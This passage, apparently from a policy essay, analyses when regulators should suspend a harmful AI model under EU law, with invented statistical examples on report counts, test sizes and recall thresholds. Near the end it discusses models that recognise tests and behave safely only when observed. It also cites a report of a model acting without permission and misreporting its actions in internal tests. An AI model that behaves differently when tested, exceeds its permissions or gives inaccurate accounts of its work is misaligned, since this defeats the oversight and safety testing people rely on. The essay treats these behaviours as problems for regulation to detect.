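Injured people can also sue. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised law on liability for defective products, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical or scientific complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. According to legal commentary published by Chambers, machine learning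 is an example of such complexity, and claimants must argue, but need not prove, that they face these difficulties. The court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the Directive, courts must take a recall or similar safety measure into account when they judge whether a product was defective, so a developer that suspends its model early may help the people who sue it.

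None of these rules requires a known failure mechanism. Article 73 and the Directive come closest because both concern a causal link, but a likely link can be enough under either. Article 93 does not mention causation, and the emergency power depends on an apparent breach of the law. None of the texts gives the number of injuries that would make a link likely.

### Explanation, pattern or proof of safety

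People have argued for three different standards, mostly about older products.

The strictest standard is that officials should be able to explain a failure before they suspend anything. Stephen Dickson relied on this standard when he defended leaving the 737 MAX in service after the first crash, and so did ARC Automotive when NHTSA wanted its inflators recalled. Russo and Williamson's thesis gives it some philosophical support, although the thesis concerns establishing causes, not acting on them. The best argument for requiring an explanation is that a pattern of harm alone does not show officials which other models share the fault, or show the developer what it has to change to have the suspension lifted.

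Requiring a known failure mechanism before suspending an AI model could rule out almost every suspension, because researchers can rarely explain a failure in terms of the network's internal workings. It would also reward developers who avoid looking for the cause. A milder standard, which requires only identifying the update or type of input that triggers the failure, is much easier to defend, because developers can sometimes do that within days.

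Hill's nickel refiners are the classic argument for suspending on a pattern alone, because workers were dying before anyone could identify the cause. A more recent argument comes from *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026), which criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one incident in one event. Its examples include pricing algorithms in the German fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose, without anyone arranging it. An investigator who examined any one of those programs might have found nothing wrong with it. The paper is about reporting, but the same reasoning applies to suspensions, because a harm that several systems produce together may never have an explanation that fits one product. However, patterns can mislead, as the complaints about X-cars did.

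Under the third standard, once a pattern appears, the developer must show that the model is safe, much as Judge Leventhal shifted the burden of proof to GM. The developer has the weights, the logs and the usage figures, and it can repeat a failure with one thing changed. The standard also gives it a reason to investigate, because missing answers count against it. But it is unclear what the developer of a chatbot could show in its defence, and requiring proof that the model never hurts anyone would amount to a ban.

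This third standard seems the most promising for opaque models if someone decides beforehand how strong the pattern must be and what the developer has to show. Both requirements can be worked out at least roughly.

### A weekly rule

The earlier formula compared the total harm that a halt would prevent with the total harm that it would do. Nobody knows at the start how long a model's suspension will last, so it is easier to work by the week. Let p be the probability that the product causes the harm, h the weekly harm that a halt would prevent if it does, and b the weekly benefit lost. Officials should suspend the model when

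p × h > b,

and should check again each week, because all three can change.

Suppose that people ask a chatbot about medicines, and that in a normal week doctors report 4 users who went to hospital after taking a wrong dose. This week they report 11. If the chatbot is responsible for the excess, h is 7 hospital stays a week. The chatbot also catches some dosing mistakes, so suppose that a week without it would do as much harm as 2 hospital stays. Then b is 2, and suspension makes sense if p is above 2/7, or about 29%. (All these numbers are invented.)

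The loss from suspending a product can be small for a while, as it was when doctors postponed RotaShield vaccinations in the summer of 1999. For an AI model, the loss is close to zero if the developer can restore an older version that worked, but it may be large if a hospital has built its routines around the model.

One objection is that the rule adds up harms and benefits regardless of who gets them. It could let a model keep injuring a few bystanders because it is useful to millions of customers. An official who thinks this is unfair can give the bystanders' injuries extra weight in h, but the rule does not determine how much.

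### Eleven reports against four expected

If the chatbot is harmless and the reports are independent, the chance of 11 or more reports in a week is about 0.003. This does not mean the chatbot is 99.7% likely to be at fault, because the calculation assumes that it is harmless.

Suppose that the AI Office checks 50 kinds of harm every week, each with an expected count of 4. At a false-alarm rate of 0.0028 per check, its 2,600 checks a year would produce about 7 false alarms. If the chatbot starts to cause two of these harms in a typical year, and the office notices both, then about 2 alarms in 9 are real, so p is about 22%. Multiplying p by 7 hospital stays gives about 1.6, which is less than the 2 that a week's suspension would cause. Officials should leave the chatbot running for now and investigate further.

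They could set the alarm at a different level, but then they would either have more false alarms or miss more real ones.

| Reports needed to raise an alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of an alarm in a given week if the chatbot causes 7 extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 56 | 77% |
| 11 | 7 | 54% |
| 13 | 0.7 | 31% |

Waiting another week is often better than moving the threshold. The chance of a second weekly count of 11 or more is 54% if the chatbot is causing 7 extra cases a week, about 190 times the 0.28% chance if the first count was a fluke. Such a count would therefore raise p, the probability that the chatbot is at fault, from 22% to about 98%.

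A second high count makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the expected count could still be wrong, or publicity could have increased the number of reports. So officials also need evidence that does not depend on the reports. With a chatbot, they can get some in an afternoon by asking it the questions the patients asked.

### What a mechanism adds

Suppose engineers discover that last week's update made the chatbot confuse milligrams with micrograms, and that the previous version answers the same questions correctly. This discovery could raise p from 22% to 90% without waiting for another week of injury data. At 90%, p × h is 6.3, so the rule clearly favours acting.

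It may no longer favour a suspension, however. If the developer can block questions about doses, the block might prevent 6 of the 7 weekly cases and do users only as much harm as 0.1 hospital stays a week. The net gain is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1, or 5.3 hospital stays avoided a week, compared with 0.9 × 7 − 2, or 4.3, for a full suspension. The block is better however certain the diagnosis is, because a full suspension could prevent at most one more case a week, and the added harm to users would equal 1.9 hospital stays.

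The block is better than a full halt only if it catches enough of the dangerous questions. If it catches only half, its net gain falls to about 3, and the full halt is better. The FAA made this kind of mistake with the 737 MAX when it relied on pilots to manage a fault it understood, with little evidence that they could. A developer that offers a filter instead of a suspension should have to show how many of the known failures the filter stops.

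### What it takes to bring a model back

Article 93 sets no test for when a suspended model can return to the market. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or if the decision rested on misleading information.

A developer that does not know the cause can still try to show that the failure has become rare. The calculation is much the same as for Samsung's replacement batteries. To put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the chance of n independent trials without a failure has to be 5% or less at that rate:

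(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000.

If one of the trials fails, the developer needs about 47,000 in total for the same confidence. A laboratory can run that many conversations far more cheaply than Samsung could have tested phones, but a person or an automatic grader has to judge the answers. If an automatic grader misses half of the failures, the developer needs 60,000 clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the developer writes 300 questions and rewords each of them 100 times, it has 30,000 trials. But if rewording makes no difference to the answers, those trials count as only 300, enough to show that the rate is below about 1 in 100.

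Even a true rate of 1 dangerous answer in 10,000 may be too high. A chatbot that answers a million questions about doses every week would give about 100 dangerous answers a week at that rate. To expect fewer than one a week, the developer would have to show a rate below 1 in a million, which takes about 3 million trials without a dangerous answer.

A repair can be tested with far fewer trials when the trigger is known. If a particular question produced the wrong dose in half of all attempts before the repair, an unrepaired model has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering it correctly ten times in a row. Ten correct answers are therefore convincing evidence that the model was repaired, but only for that question. It would be reasonable to require a short test for reported faults and a long test for unreported ones.

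### Unknown usage and frequent updates

Often only the developer knows how many people use a model, and for what. Suppose the official who expected 4 reports had underestimated the chatbot's use by half. The expected count is then 8, and the chance of 11 or more reports is 18%, which is too high to count as a signal.

Under the Directive, a court must presume a defect when a company withholds relevant evidence. A regulator could likewise use the least favourable plausible figure until the developer supplies a better one. The regulator would need hardly any usage figures to act on some harms, such as Talkie's sexual messages to a 12-year-old.

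When a developer updates a model often, an official who starts a new count with every version may never see a problem. Suppose the chatbot causes 2 extra cases a week on top of the usual 4, and the developer replaces the model every two weeks. Each version then has about 12 reports against 8 expected, and chance alone would produce at least that many 11% of the time. Over ten weeks, the five versions together have about 60 reports against 40 expected, and chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in 500 times.

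Counts should therefore continue across versions unless the developer can show that an update removed the fault. Samsung's replacement phones are a good reason not to assume that a fix has worked. Under a similar rule in the Directive, a maker cannot escape liability by proving that a defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update under the maker's control. The Omnibus is more lenient. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules begin will come under them only if their design changes significantly, so their coverage will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

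Updates also have an advantage, as with GPT-4o, because officials can check whether the reports fall when the developer restores the previous version.

### Deliberate misuse and shared failures

Under the rule, h includes only the harm that a suspension would prevent. If 5 of the 7 weekly cases came from people who wanted a dangerous answer and would have got it from another chatbot, h would fall to 2. With b also at 2, no probability would be high enough to justify a suspension. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5.

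But if attackers can easily switch to another product, honest users often can too, so b should also fall. Every developer whose product has the same weakness can argue that attackers would switch, and if officials accept this each time, they will never act against any of them. When several products share a fault, officials should calculate p, h and b for the whole group and consider restricting all of them at once.

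The EU has already decided what evidence is enough for one kind of misuse. From December 2, 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general image tools if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. An official can establish the first condition by getting the tool to produce such images repeatedly, without counting victims or knowing why the model produces them. Providers cannot defend a tool by showing that others do the same. Lawmakers could write such a strict rule because b is close to zero when the lost function is making these images.

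All copies of a model normally share the same faults, which affects both the number of reports and the harm. The probability of 0.003 holds only if reports arrive independently. Suppose instead that a single bad answer spreads online and several people follow it, so that reports arrive in batches of four, with an average of one batch a week. The expected number of reports is still 4 a week, but the chance of 11 or more is now 8%. The office's 50 weekly checks would then produce about 200 false alarms a year. Where they can, officials should count several reports of the same answer as one event.

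A shared fault can also do much more harm than you would expect from the count so far. If there is a 1% chance each week that unusual conditions will set off the fault in every copy and send 500 people to hospital, this adds 5 to h, raising it from 7 to 12 in the example. The probability needed for a suspension then drops from 29% to 17%. Nobody will know the 1% precisely, but leaving it out means assuming that it is zero.

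### Models that behave differently when tested

The 30,000 trials are much weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and gives only safe answers in those. Then only 3,000 of the clean trials count as evidence, and the developer has shown only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about ordinary use.

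A failed test is still good evidence if a model behaves better when observed, because the model is probably at least as bad when unobserved. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went ahead without permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI therefore had good grounds to shelve it.

Officials can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real conversations with the users' names removed. The Commission's implementing regulation also lets it demand access to a model's weights and permission to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, which researchers need for steering experiments. The Commission can make the provider switch off logs that would record its access. That should stop a company from preparing its model for the inspectors' questions, but the model could still recognise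 a test by its content.

A gradual return avoids the problem because officials observe the chatbot with real users instead of in a test. Suppose the chatbot goes back to a tenth of its users for ten weeks. Officials should expect about 4 reports in that time if the repair worked, and about 11 if the old fault is still there. One week of full use would give the same comparison, and the same 7 extra people would go to hospital if the repair had failed. But with the cases spread over ten weeks, officials could stop the trial after the first few.
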